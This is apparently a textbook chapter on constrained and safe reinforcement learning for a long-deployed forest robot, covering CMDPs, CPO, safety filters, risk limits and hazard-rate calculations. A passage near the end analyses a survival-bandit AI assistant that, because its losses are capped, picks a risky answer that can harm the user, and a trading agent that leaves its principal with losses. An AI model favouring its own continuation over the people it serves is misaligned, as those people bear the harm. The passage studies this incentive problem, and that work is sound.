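The safety filters and backup plans of the previous section need a model of how the robot moves. For some parts of the forest robot's job, such as keeping its footing on wet leaves, nobody has an accurate one. Engineers then often use reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to collect more. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may try anything that could raise the reward. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a factory arm that could damage itself, the plant or the people working nearby while learning to assemble a new product.

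Writing a constraint into the learning problem is much easier than guaranteeing that the agent meets it, especially before the agent has finished learning.

### A reward and a separate limit on cost

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of reaching each next state from the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit $d$ on the expected total:

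$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,C(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, and $J_R$ is the same sum with rewards in place of costs. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later steps less weight. A problem can have several costs, each with its own limit.

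For the forest robot, a designer might give one point per tree and separately count the minutes the battery spends below its reserve, with a limit of two a day. The designer doesn't have to decide how many trees a minute below the reserve is worth, which avoids the tuning problem of objectives that mix the task and energy. If the problem is small and the model is known, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. Learning methods are for problems that are too large for this or have no known model.

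The discount factor matters a great deal in long deployments because it sets how much future costs count. If a walking controller makes 50 decisions a second with $\gamma=0.99$, a cost ten seconds ahead has less than 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one, and a flat battery an hour ahead has practically none. A limit on discounted cost can therefore discourage the controller from falling, but not from running out of power. To cover energy, the designer needs a slower layer that decides perhaps once a minute, or a limit on the undiscounted total over a fixed period.

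### Putting a price on cost

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost. The agent alternates between two steps. It improves its policy on the combined score $J_R-\lambda J_C$, and then it adjusts the price:

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big)$$

The penalty weight rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it, at a rate set by $\eta$. Achiam and colleagues describe a method of this type that Chow and co-authors published in 2015, which learns the penalty weight and the policy together.

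Suppose the forest robot has to learn how far to go each day. If it goes $x$ hundred metres, it surveys $8x-x^2$ trees on average and spends $x$ minutes below its reserve, and the limit is two minutes. For a given multiplier $\lambda$, the best distance is $(8-\lambda)/2$ hundred metres. The multiplier starts at zero, so on the first day the robot goes 400 metres and spends four minutes below the reserve. With a step size of $\eta=1$, it goes 300 metres the next day, then 250, then 225. It approaches the correct distance of 200 metres but exceeds the limit every day. With $\eta=3$, it goes 400 metres, then 100, 250 and 175, and exceeds the limit every other day.

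The method's main weakness is that the penalty rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, so the agent learns the limit by breaking it. A high starting penalty avoids some early violations, but the robot then does too little work until the penalty has come down. Achiam and colleagues accept that such methods can converge to policies that satisfy the constraint, but this doesn't guarantee that the policies used during training satisfy it. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) adds that the convergence guarantees rely on restrictive assumptions.

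### Small steps within an estimated limit

Achiam and colleagues designed constrained policy optimisation (CPO) to keep the intermediate policies close to the limit as well. The agent first runs its current policy $\pi_k$ and records the rewards and costs. From these it estimates the advantage of each action, meaning how much more reward ($A_R$) or cost ($A_C$) the action brings than the policy's usual behaviour in the same state. It then looks for a new policy that solves

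$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[A_R]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi_k)+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[A_C]\le d,\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta$$

The left side of the cost constraint is the new policy's predicted cost, which is the old policy's cost plus the estimated change. The last constraint keeps the new policy inside a "trust region" around the old one by limiting the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ.

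The agent needs the trust region because its data come from states that the current policy visited. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the estimated reward matches the true reward in value and slope at the current policy. The estimate is therefore accurate for policies close to the current one, but it may not be for policies further away.

Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on how far a single update can overshoot:

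$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\epsilon_C$ is the size of the new policy's average cost advantage in the state where it is largest. The bound is loose. Mestres and colleagues ran CPO for comparison with $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, which makes the permitted overshoot about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_C$. If a step can cost at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100 anyway, so the bound adds information only when $\epsilon_C$ is below about 0.07. Raising $\gamma$ to take in more distant costs makes the bound looser still.

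A version of the update that penalises changes to the policy, instead of using a trust region, has a full guarantee. Achiam and colleagues didn't use it because the penalties become so large for $\gamma$ near 1 that each update would hardly change the policy.

The overshoot bound also assumes that the agent solves the update problem exactly. In practice, the agent works from a finite sample. *TRC* (2023) describes how it also replaces the reward and cost with linear approximations and the divergence with a quadratic one. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) reports that the resulting errors force CPO to take extra steps to recover from violations, and that these steps may not work well. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) splits the update in two, first improving the reward and then moving to the nearest policy that meets the constraint.

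Achiam and colleagues claimed that CPO achieves "near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration" and used it to train neural networks with thousands of parameters on simulated walking tasks. However, *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists CPO among the algorithms that ensure safety only at convergence. The two descriptions are compatible if the first refers to the exact update and the second to the algorithm people actually run.

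### The same average cost on two robots

Suppose one robot scrapes its casing on a tree every day, at a cost of 1. Another has a one in a hundred chance each day of falling into a ditch, at a cost of 100. Both have an average cost of 1 a day, so a CMDP with a limit of 1 accepts both. After a year the first robot is scratched but working, while the second has probably been in the ditch for months, because the daily risk accumulates.

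The designer could raise the penalty for a fall from 100 to 10,000, but this works only if the agent can estimate how often falls happen. If it runs 50 episodes before each update, about 60 per cent of the batches will contain no falls, and the measured penalty in those batches will be zero. A Lagrangian method then lowers its multiplier, and CPO allows riskier behaviour because the estimate is below the limit.

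A limit on average risk also allows the robot to exceed that limit on some days. Suppose a safe route passes 20 trees, and a riskier one passes 30 but strands the robot one time in twenty. If the limit is an average of 0.01 strandings a day, the robot does best by taking the riskier route at random on one day in five, for an average of 22 trees a day. On the days it takes that route, its risk is five times the limit.

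Designers can put the limit on something other than the average:

| What the limit applies to | Scraped robot | Ditch robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per day | 1 | 1 |
| Tail cost: average over the worst 5 per cent of days | 1 | 20 |
| Probability of a fall on a given day | 0 | 1 per cent |
| Every state: the robot must never be in the ditch | met | broken |

The tail measure is conditional value at risk, which gives *TRC* its name. It distinguishes the two robots, but the designer still has to assign the fall a numerical severity. A chance constraint limits the probability of any violation over a stated period, so the designer has to define a violation instead of a severity. If scrapes count as violations, the scraped robot fails every day.

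The barrier condition enforces a limit on every state. A CMDP can express the same requirement by setting the limit on a non-negative cost to zero, since a cost that is never negative can average zero only if it is positive with probability zero. But many learning methods assume that disturbances follow a bell curve, which means they can be arbitrarily large. Some disturbance could then always push the robot out of a bounded safe set, so no policy can guarantee that the robot stays inside, and the most anyone can prove is that it does so with high probability.

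Mestres and colleagues relate chance constraints to average limits using the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. An agent that averages at most 0.1 unsafe steps per episode therefore completes at least 90 per cent of its episodes without any. But an agent can meet that 90 per cent level and still exceed the average limit. If every fall leaves a robot down for 50 unsafe steps, the average limit allows a fall in only one episode in 500, while the chance constraint allows one in ten, so the average limit can exclude policies that the designer would have accepted.

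Constraining the average is a poor choice when the harm is to people. Nobody would accept a robot that hits a walker once a year, even if it passes everyone else at a generous distance.

### Safety before the policy is finished

A robot can fall a million times while learning in simulation, and the falls use only computing time. If engineers then freeze the policy and install it, only the finished policy has to be safe, but it must be safe in the real forest as well as the simulated one.

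When an agent keeps learning in the field, every intermediate policy controls the real machine. In the Lagrangian example, the robot would have been running on a real battery on the days it went too far. The agent may also never reach a final policy, because joints wear and undergrowth grows back while it learns. It therefore needs $J_C(\pi_n)\le d$ for every policy $\pi_n$ that it runs, including the earliest. Researchers call this problem safe exploration.

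The agent has to find out which actions are safe without trying the unsafe ones. Vignola and colleagues point out that no policy can be certified as safe without some prior knowledge of the dynamics, so methods with guarantees start from a policy already known to be safe and expand outwards from it. This limits which safe policies they can find. For example, a plot on the far side of a bog may be safe for the robot to survey, but the robot can't learn this if every way of finding out requires a policy it can't certify. For the same reason, the optimality theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* covers only policies connected to the starting ones by a continuous chain of safe policies.

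Methods with strong guarantees have long been available for small problems with finitely many states. Vignola and colleagues say that these methods scale poorly to continuous problems, and that the planning methods that do handle continuous problems must solve an optimisation problem at every step, which takes significant computation.

### A filter around the learned policy

Another approach leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and puts a safety filter between the policy and the motors. The filter can be the barrier program of the previous section, with the learned policy as the nominal controller. When the agent's actions are discrete, researchers usually call the filter a shield, and it removes any action after which a violation could no longer be prevented. If its model is right, the filter protects the agent as much under an untrained policy as under a trained one.

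The filter also changes what the policy learns. When the robot on the line is at a point where the barrier lets it stand still or turn back but not go further out, the filter changes a proposed outward speed of 2 metres a minute to zero, and does the same to a proposed 10. Both proposals bring the same reward, so training doesn't favour the slower one, and the policy may go on proposing 10 until training ends. The policy and filter work well together, but the policy alone could be dangerous if someone later removed the filter or installed the policy on another robot.

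A small penalty on the size of the filter's corrections encourages the agent to propose permitted actions. The penalty needs tuning, but a poorly chosen value mainly affects how much work the robot does, because the filter still enforces the constraint.

An agent that is learning a model of its own motion should store the action its motors carried out, not the one it proposed. Otherwise, if it proposes moving at 10 metres a minute and the proposal is replaced by a stop, it will wrongly learn that commanding that speed leaves it where it is.

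Adding the filter only after training causes a different problem. Suppose a policy has learned to skip the nearby trees and head for a dense stand 430 metres away. The filter would turn the robot back before it arrived, so it would return each day having measured almost nothing. An agent trained with the filter could have learned to measure the nearby trees instead.

Mestres and colleagues object that filtering doesn't directly address how to find the best policy subject to the constraints. For a long deployment, the filter's need for a model is probably the more serious limitation, since the lack of a model was the reason for using learning. Engineers can sensibly filter the quantities they can model, such as charge and distance from the dock, and let the agent learn what they can't, such as how to place its feet. The filter then doesn't protect against hazards that only the learned part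 encounters.

### Checking each policy against several models

Vignola and colleagues propose sampling-based safe reinforcement learning for cases where the dynamics are only partly known. The method starts with a rough model of the robot and a Gaussian process for the model's errors, and uses them to draw $M$ sample models. Each sample is a guess at how the robot would respond to any action in any state.

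Before each episode the agent looks for the policy with the highest reward under the average model, among those that satisfy

$$J_C(\pi,f^m)\ \le\ d-\Delta\qquad\text{for every sampled model } f^1,\dots,f^M$$

where $\Delta$ is a safety margin. It runs that policy, adds the new data to the Gaussian process, and trims every sample to fit within the narrower range of plausible models.

The policy must satisfy all the samples together. Suppose three sampled models give the robot on the line return speeds of 5, 8 and 11 metres a minute. Under a policy for the average speed of 8, the robot could turn back at 240 metres with 40 per cent charge and be expected to dock with its 10 per cent reserve. If the true speed is 5, it runs out of charge 40 metres short of the dock. Under a policy that works in all three models, it turns back at 150 metres with the same charge. As data rule out the slow model,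 the robot can go further.

The agent also has to gather useful data. Other methods add a bonus to the reward for visiting uncertain states, whose size needs careful tuning. Vignola and colleagues instead make exploration a constraint by requiring the total uncertainty along the planned path to reach a set threshold. If the most rewarding safe policy already passes through uncertain states, the constraint changes nothing. When no safe policy can reach the threshold, there is little left to learn and exploration stops.

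The safety theorem guarantees that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy the agent runs keeps its expected cost within the limit, for all episodes at once. The proof relies on drawing enough samples that at least one is almost certainly close to the true dynamics everywhere. A policy that meets the limit in every sample also meets it in the close one, and the margin $\Delta$ covers the remaining difference.

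The theorem assumes that the noise is Gaussian, that the true dynamics lie within a known distance of the starting model, and that at least one policy is safe under every model within that distance. Another theorem, which also assumes extra smoothness conditions, shows that the agent finishes exploring after a finite number of episodes and ends with a policy that is nearly optimal among those it can reach.

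The required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. If each variable adds 5 to the exponent in Vignola and colleagues' formula, finding a close sample with 95 per cent confidence takes about 66,000 samples with two variables and about $5\times10^{15}$ with seven. They call their bound a conservative worst case and used far fewer samples. The margin $\Delta$ grows with the square of the episode's length, which is a problem for agents that run all day. Like the learned disturbance sets of Emam and colleagues, the theory also treats the true dynamics as fixed, so wear could make all the trimmed samples wrong at once.

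In simulations of swinging up a pendulum and a pole on a cart, the method stayed within the cost limit in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. The tests used 30 sampled models and five random seeds. A version that applied the constraint only to the average model broke the limit on both tasks.

Even these simulations departed from the theory. The main runs used a sampling method that needed less computation but isn't covered by the theorems, and fixed penalties replaced hard constraints. In a separate comparison on the cart task, a variant that drew new samples after each episode violated the constraints by small amounts.

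The hardware trial used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a point behind some tyres without hitting them, making 60 decisions a second. A Gaussian process would have been too slow for the car's 45 inputs, so the team used five neural networks instead. They first collected 25,000 steps, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but mediocre policy. The car then learned on the track for 75 episodes, and the team repeated the process with three random seeds. The car earned more reward than the starting policy, and its cost stayed within the limit throughout. A car that used only the networks' average prediction had higher costs.

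The learning took place on a real machine, which is rare in this literature. But the cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the limit deliberately allowed light contact with the tyres. Each point on the cost curve averages only three runs, so the curve could easily miss a rare hard crash. Vignola and colleagues state that the theorems don't apply to the neural-network version and bound only the expected cost, not the cost of each run. The method also needs someone to return the car to the start after every episode. A robot alone in a forest has nobody to do that, and if it gets stuck in a bog, it can't start another episode.

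### Filtering the learning update

Mestres and colleagues apply the idea of a safety filter to the learning process itself. Let $\theta$ be the parameters of the policy, such as the weights of a neural network. Let $V_0(\theta)$ be the expected reward with its sign reversed, so that lower is better, and let $V_1(\theta)$ be the amount by which the policy exceeds its safety limit, which is zero or negative for a safe policy. Ordinary learning moves the parameters in the direction $-\nabla V_0$. Their method, robust safe gradient flow, takes the nearest direction $\xi$ that satisfies a safety condition:

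$$\min_{\xi}\ \tfrac12\|\xi+\nabla V_0\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \alpha V_1+\nabla V_1\cdot\xi+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\|\xi\|^2\le 0$$

This is close to the barrier program, with the policy's parameters as the state, the learning update as the action and $-V_1$ as the barrier function. The further a policy is inside the safety limit, the faster an update may move it towards that limit. The term with $\beta$ allows for the finite size of learning steps. If the gradients are exact, the steps are small enough and the starting policy is safe, every later policy is also safe.

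A real agent has to estimate $V_1$ and both gradients from trial episodes. Write $e_k$ for the value of $V_1$ after $k$ updates, so that $e_0$ belongs to the starting policy. For a run of $K$ updates, the central theorem gives a bound that holds at every update together, with a confidence of at least $1-K\bar\delta$:

$$e_k\ \le\ w_k\,e_0+(1-w_k)\,b$$

Here $\bar\delta$ is the permitted chance of a bad estimate at one update, and the weight $w_k$ starts at 1 and shrinks towards zero as learning proceeds. If the first policy is safe, no later policy exceeds the limit by more than $b$. If it is unsafe, the excess shrinks towards $b$. The size of $b$ depends on the bias of the estimates and the number of trial episodes. A designer who wants no violation at all can tighten the limit by $b$. The theorem assumes that the safety gradient changes smoothly, that the steps are small enough, that each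 update has a permitted direction, and that the agent runs enough episodes per update.

The stated confidence falls linearly with the number of updates. From the settings in the paper, the training run for one of the humanoid tasks took about 6,000 updates. If each had one chance in 10,000 of a bad estimate, the theorem would hold with only 40 per cent confidence by the end, and after 10,000 updates it would guarantee nothing. For a run of known length, this is easy to fix by lowering the chance of a bad estimate, $\bar\delta$, because the required number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of $1/\bar\delta$. If an agent learns for as long as it operates, the number of updates is not known in advance, so the chance of error would have to shrink with each update for the chances to add up to a fixed total. Vignola and colleagues use a schedule like this for the variant of their method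 that redraws its samples.

The number of episodes per update is a bigger obstacle because it also grows with the number of parameters, and the humanoid's network has more than 160,000. If each component of the gradient estimate is at most 1 in size and the tolerance is 0.1, the formula requires about 800 million episodes per update for 95 per cent confidence over the whole run. In the actual training, 4,096 simulated robots ran for about half a second each.

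The practical version computes each update with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm with no constraints. If the update satisfies the safety condition, the agent applies it, and otherwise it uses the filtered direction. The team had meant to limit the probability of any violation, but learning tended to stall, perhaps because each episode gives only one yes-or-no signal, so they limited a discounted cumulative cost instead. In theory, limiting this cost also limits the probability of a violation, but at the humanoid's settings the upper bound is about 3, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

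A Unitree G1 humanoid robot was trained in simulation to walk, squat and crawl within limits, such as keeping its base at least 0.4 metres up while squatting, and its base and head below 0.2 metres while crawling. Across five random seeds, the method had far fewer violations than plain PPO when walking and ended with a similar reward. When squatting, it was safer than CPO and earned more reward, and it was safer than a Lagrangian version of PPO with nearly the same reward.

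Plain PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well as the constrained method when the penalty's weight was right. Mestres and colleagues say that the right weight depends heavily on the task and that it's unclear how to choose it in advance. This is a fair argument that constraints are more convenient, but it doesn't show that the constrained method reaches policies that a well-tuned penalty could not.

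They also trained a small Crazyflie drone in simulation to fly to changing targets among obstacles, some of which moved towards it. The method kept violations low throughout training. PPO with penalties achieved a higher return but was less safe, and larger penalties made its training unstable.

The team then ran the learned policies on a real G1 and Crazyflie without further training. They report that the drone avoided obstacles and stayed inside its arena, but give no count of trials or failures for either machine. They concede that the experiments don't meet the theory's requirements on step size and number of episodes, and that they have no tight bounds on the bias of their estimates. They also acknowledge that the crawling limit changed during training, which the analysis doesn't directly cover, and that the guarantees are loose compared with the safety they observed.

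All the learning took place in simulation, so a bound on violations during learning could only have protected simulated robots. The real humanoid and drone ran finished policies, and their safety depended on how closely the simulator matched the laboratory. To prepare for differences, the team randomly varied conditions such as friction, drag and sensor error during training.

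## Calculations of when survival should outrank performance

Barrier functions and constrained learning start from a limit already chosen, such as a 10 per cent battery reserve. They don't help the designer decide how strict the limit should be. The right limit depends on how much the agent produces, how often such agents fail permanently and how long the owner needs this one.

### Output, risk and time

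The hazard rate $\lambda$ is the probability per unit of time that a working agent fails for good. If $\lambda$ stays constant, the chance that the agent still works after $t$ days is $e^{-\lambda t}$. An agent that produces $r$ units a day until it fails therefore has an expected total output over $T$ days of

$$\int_0^T r\,e^{-\lambda t}\,dt=\frac{r\,(1-e^{-\lambda T})}{\lambda}$$

The forest robot could run in two modes. In the careful mode, it surveys one plot a day with $\lambda=0.002$, so it lasts 500 days on average. In the fast mode, it surveys 1.3 plots a day with $\lambda=0.004$.

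| Length of deployment | Careful robot (plots) | Fast robot (plots) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29.1 | 36.8 |
| 310 days | 231 | 231 |
| 1,000 days | 432 | 319 |
| No end date | 500 | 325 |

The benefit of speed grows in proportion to $T$. The output lost to failures grows at first with $T^2$, because a longer deployment has more chances to fail and more work to lose. The ranking changes where the two totals are equal, which happens when $1-x=0.65\,(1-x^2)$, with $x=e^{-0.002T}$. The solution is $x\approx0.538$, which gives a $T$ of about 310 days.

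Small daily risks compound. A robot with a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving each day has a 97 per cent chance of lasting a month, but only about a 69 per cent chance of lasting a year ($0.999^{365}$) and a 16 per cent chance of lasting five. For a 99 per cent chance of lasting a year, the daily risk can be no more than about one in 36,000.

The crossover point is sensitive to the hazard rates. If the fast robot's rate were 0.003 instead of 0.004, the careful robot would need about 740 days to catch up, and at 0.0026 or below it never would. Such differences are hard to measure, even over many years of operation. Suppose an owner runs robots for a combined 4,500 days, or about twelve robot-years, replacing each one that fails. The owner should expect 9 losses at the careful rate and 18 at the fast rate. If the owner treats 15 or more losses as a sign of the higher rate, the test will mistake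 careful robots for fast ones about 4 per cent of the time and fast robots for careful ones about 21 per cent of the time.

The robot can change speed during the deployment. Let $V$ be the output it can still expect if it survives. Working fast for a day gains 0.3 plots and adds a 0.002 chance of losing $V$, so it is worthwhile only when $V$ is below 150 plots, which happens once about 155 days remain. Over 310 days, a robot that starts carefully and speeds up halfway surveys an expected 243 plots, compared with 231 at either fixed speed. Maximizing expected output therefore favors working carefully at first and fast later, without a separate rule about survival. This supports the reply from the first section that a good enough objective already rewards survival, provided that the designer knows the hazard rates and includes in $V$ whatever the robot is worth after the deployment ends.

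Discounting future output favours the fast robot. If output $t$ days ahead has weight $e^{-\delta t}$, the expected total with no end date becomes $r/(\lambda+\delta)$. The discount rate $\delta$ acts like an extra hazard that both robots face equally, so the difference between their own hazards matters less. The careful robot comes out ahead only if $\delta$ is below about 0.0047 a day, meaning that output takes at least 149 days to lose half its weight. Even with a discount factor of 0.99 a day and no end date, the fast robot has the higher expected discounted total, 92.5 to 83.0.

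Some owners have a good reason to discount future results, such as needing the data this season or expecting to lose their funding. But engineers often choose a discount factor to make a learning algorithm converge, and in doing so they may unknowingly decide how much weight the agent's survival gets.

### Time to failure for a walking machine

Engineers can use a model to calculate the hazard rate for one kind of failure, a walking robot's fall. Byl and Tedrake did this for two simple machines in *Metastable Walking Machines* (2009). The rimless wheel has eight spokes around a weight and rolls downhill from spoke to spoke. The compass-gait walker has two rigid legs joined at the hip.

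On a constant slope, both machines can be stable in the usual sense. If they start close enough to their steady gait, they settle into it and continue forever. Byl and Tedrake drew the slope at random for every step. If the slopes follow a bell curve, a bad enough step or run of steps will eventually make the machine fall, with probability one. Under the usual test, every such walker would count as unstable, including one that walks for years.

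Physicists call a state metastable if it lasts a long time but is certain to end. Byl and Tedrake apply the term to walking and use the expected number of steps before a fall, the mean first-passage time, as the measure of stability. They divide the machine's possible motions into a grid of states and add one "fallen" state that it can't leave. If $T_{ij}$ is the probability of going from state $i$ to state $j$ in one step, the expected number of steps $m_i$ from state $i$ satisfies

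$$m_i=1+\sum_{j\ \text{not fallen}}T_{ij}\,m_j$$

This is a set of linear equations, which a computer solves directly.

With an average slope of 8 degrees and a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the rimless wheel took an average of about 643,600 steps before it failed, or about a week at one step a second. Its starting speed hardly mattered, because roughly half of that speed's influence disappeared with each step. Its risk of failure soon settled at about 1.6 in a million per step, so the constant hazard rate in the formula above is a good approximation, though it would be less accurate for a machine that wears out.

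Mean time to failure can also distinguish between two walkers that would both walk forever on a constant slope. When a 4-degree slope varied by half a degree, one unpowered compass-gait walker averaged about 180,000 steps, while another with its weight distributed differently averaged about 20. When the variation rose to one degree, the better walker's average also fell sharply, though Byl and Tedrake give two different figures for it, 390 steps and about 20.

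They then added a hip motor and a push from the back foot, and computed a policy that chose the angle between the legs at each step to postpone a fall as long as possible. When step heights varied by 1 centimetre, the powered walker averaged 76 steps if it knew only the statistics of the terrain, and 12,000 if it also knew the height of the next step. When they varied by half a centimetre, it averaged roughly ten thousand steps without knowing the next height and more than a billion with it. Knowing the next step's height therefore helped the walker survive far longer than better use of the terrain statistics could have.

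An objective that counts seconds before a fall would reward a robot for never setting off, if it can stand without falling. Counting steps avoids this because standing still earns no credit. Byl and Tedrake note that designers can also count distance. Expected distance before a fall equals $r/\lambda$, the expected output with no end date, so it already balances speed against risk.

The policy was computed with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, which gives a fall 50 steps ahead about 0.5% of the weight of an immediate one. This probably does little harm in walking, because the effects of one step fade within a few more.

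These are idealised, two-dimensional computer models, and Byl and Tedrake say that the grid method won't scale to more complicated machines. They suggest estimating the time to failure with reinforcement learning instead, possibly on a real robot without a model. That should be practical for a robot that falls every few hundred steps, but one that falls once in a million steps would provide very few falls to learn from.

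### Risk limits for rovers

A long mean time to failure doesn't guarantee that a particular mission will succeed. At a constant hazard rate, 63 per cent of agents fail before the mean time, and one in ten fails within about a tenth of it. An owner with a single irreplaceable rover may prefer to limit the probability of loss directly. This is a chance constraint, applied to planning:

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}[\text{scientific return}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr(\text{rover lost before the mission ends})\le\Delta$$

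Solar-powered rovers near the Moon's south pole show why the plan has to cover the whole mission. Scientists want samples from craters that sunlight never reaches. Even outside these craters, the Sun stays so low that the shadows keep moving, and a safe resting place may be dark within days. The planner therefore has to choose places and times together.

Suppose a rover can last 40 hours in the dark, and each of two independent faults has a 5 per cent chance of stopping it for 12 hours. A 30-hour crossing fails if either fault occurs, a risk of 9.75 per cent. A 25-hour crossing fails only if both occur, a risk of 0.25 per cent. Giving up five hours in the crater therefore reduces the rover's risk by a factor of 39.

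*A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach* treats landing safely on Mars and then driving to the scientific sites as one chance-constrained problem. Because the probabilities of disturbances are unknown for some stages, the method combines average costs with worst-case costs. High-resolution maps produce hundreds of millions of states, so the researchers used fast algorithms from image processing. They describe their results as preliminary.

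A risk limit also implies a minimum value for the rover, which can be measured in samples. Suppose three craters would yield 10, 20 and 30 samples, with a 1, 3 and 6 per cent chance respectively of losing the rover. Visiting all three in that order yields 56 samples on average, with a total risk of 9.7 per cent. A limit of 5 per cent rules out the third crater and reduces the average to 29. If the rover survives the first two craters, visiting the third would yield an expected 28.2 samples for a 6 per cent risk. Skipping it makes sense only if the surviving rover is worth more than 470 samples, nearly eight times what all three craters contain. Designers who choose a limit because it is a round number may not realise that it implies such a value.

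The limit also has to cover the whole mission rather than each new plan. A planner that is allowed a 5 per cent risk of loss in each weekly plan can reach a total risk of 40 per cent in ten weeks.

### Agents with a cap on their losses

So far, failure has cost the agent its future output and nothing else. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study what happens when failure also wipes out the agent's debts. They use a survival bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random rewards and has to stop when its budget reaches zero. The budget $b$ rises and falls with the rewards but can't go below zero. If an outcome would cost more than the agent has left, the agent loses only what it has. The value of continuing from budget $b$ is

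$$v_t(b)=\mathbb{E}\big[\max(-b,R)\big]+\sum_{b'>0}\Pr(b'\mid b)\,v_{t+1}(b')$$

where $R$ is the reward and $b'$ is the next budget. The first term favours risk, because it cuts off large losses. The second favours caution, because an agent that has stopped earns nothing more.

Their main example is an AI assistant whose budget is a user's remaining satisfaction. A satisfied user adds 10 to it and a neutral one adds 1, while a dissatisfied user subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant can ask for more detail, which always leaves the user neutral. It can give a moderate answer, which satisfies the user 90 per cent of the time and dissatisfies them otherwise. Or it can give an extreme, deeply detailed answer, which satisfies the user 95 per cent of the time and leaves them very dissatisfied otherwise. With one round left and a budget of 10, the values are:

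| Action | Expected reward in full | Expected reward with losses capped at 10 | Chance of ending the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for detail | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Moderate answer | 7 | 8 | 10 per cent |
| Extreme answer | 4.5 | 9 | 5 per cent |

Without the cap, the extreme answer is worth $0.95\times10-0.05\times100=4.5$. With the cap, its bad outcome counts as a loss of 10 instead of 100, so its value rises to 9 and exceeds the moderate answer's 8. This happens because the cap makes a loss of 100 no worse for the assistant than a loss of 20, and the extreme answer goes wrong half as often as the moderate one. An assistant that chose whichever answer made its own survival more likely would also pick the extreme one, so protecting the agent's survival doesn't necessarily protect the person it works for.

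That person, whom economists call the principal, may have to bear the whole loss. Jarne Ornia and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades for a company. If the company goes bankrupt, the agent stops collecting rewards, while the people behind it may still owe money. The forest robot could end up in a similar position. If it has 2 per cent of its battery left and no way home, it loses nothing under an objective that counts only trees by trying to cross the bog for one more, even though its owner would much rather collect it from the path.

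Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that the agent's behaviour depends on its budget and on how many rounds remain. With a large enough budget, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward, because no likely run of losses can stop it. With a small budget, it can become overcautious when many rounds remain, passing up good rewards to avoid being stopped, and reckless when few remain. In the assistant example, a low-budget agent chooses the extreme answer when the horizon is 100 rounds but not when it is 200. The forest robot sped up halfway through its deployment for a related reason, although its losses had no cap.

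Increasing the penalty for the harmful outcome doesn't help once the loss exceeds the agent's budget. An agent with a budget of 10 loses the same amount whether the penalty is 100 or 1,000. The principal has to make a safe alternative more attractive instead. Rewarding satisfied users wouldn't help, because the extreme answer also produces them. Asking for detail is the only action that leads to a neutral user, so the principal can add a bonus of more than 8 to that outcome, bringing its value above 9. The bonus should apply only when the budget is low, or the assistant may keep asking questions all day.

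Jarne Ornia and colleagues can guarantee that changing the rewards will prevent the harm only if the agent has an action that shares no outcomes with the harmful one. They assume that the principal can reward outcomes but not control actions directly. A robot's designer can often do both, and a filter that forbids the bog at every battery level doesn't depend on how much the robot has left to lose.

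Another remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead. The extra planning horizon it needs is roughly proportional to the value at stake divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability, so if that advantage is small, the horizon may have to be very long. Longer planning also takes more computation and can make the agent too cautious. Even with a longer horizon, the agent doesn't bear the principal's loss and avoids the harmful action only to keep operating.

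The theory assumes one resource, known probabilities and an agent that plans perfectly. In a small test, Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave language models one dollar and a choice each round between a sure dollar and a coin flip to win or lose ten dollars. Over three rounds, flipping first gives an expected final budget of \$6.88, compared with \$6.50 for taking the sure dollar first, because a player who loses pays only what they have left. Three reasoning models chose the flip when told to take as long as they needed, and the sure dollar when told to answer quickly. All the models chose the sure dollar in a ten-round game.

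This agrees with the theory, but the evidence is a handful of single answers, and the researchers say they didn't aim for statistical significance. The instructions also didn't make clear whether a player who lost would still owe the other nine dollars. One of the models that chose the sure dollar counted the debt, so some of the difference may come from how the models read the rules.

### When a robot is cheap enough to lose

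The comparison between the careful and fast robots assumed that nobody replaces a robot that fails. If the owner can replace it immediately at a cost of $c$, measured in plots, the long-run net output is $r-\lambda c$ a day. The careful robot yields $1-0.002c$ and the fast one $1.3-0.004c$, so the fast robot is better whenever a replacement costs less than 150 plots, however long the deployment lasts. At a cost of 50 plots, the fast robot nets 1.1 a day and the careful one 0.9. At 300 plots, the fast robot nets 0.1 and the careful one 0.4. A long deployment therefore justifies putting survival first only if losing the robot is also expensive. The calculation covers only the owner's loss, and a robot that could fall on someone shouldn't be treated as expendable, however little it costs to replace.

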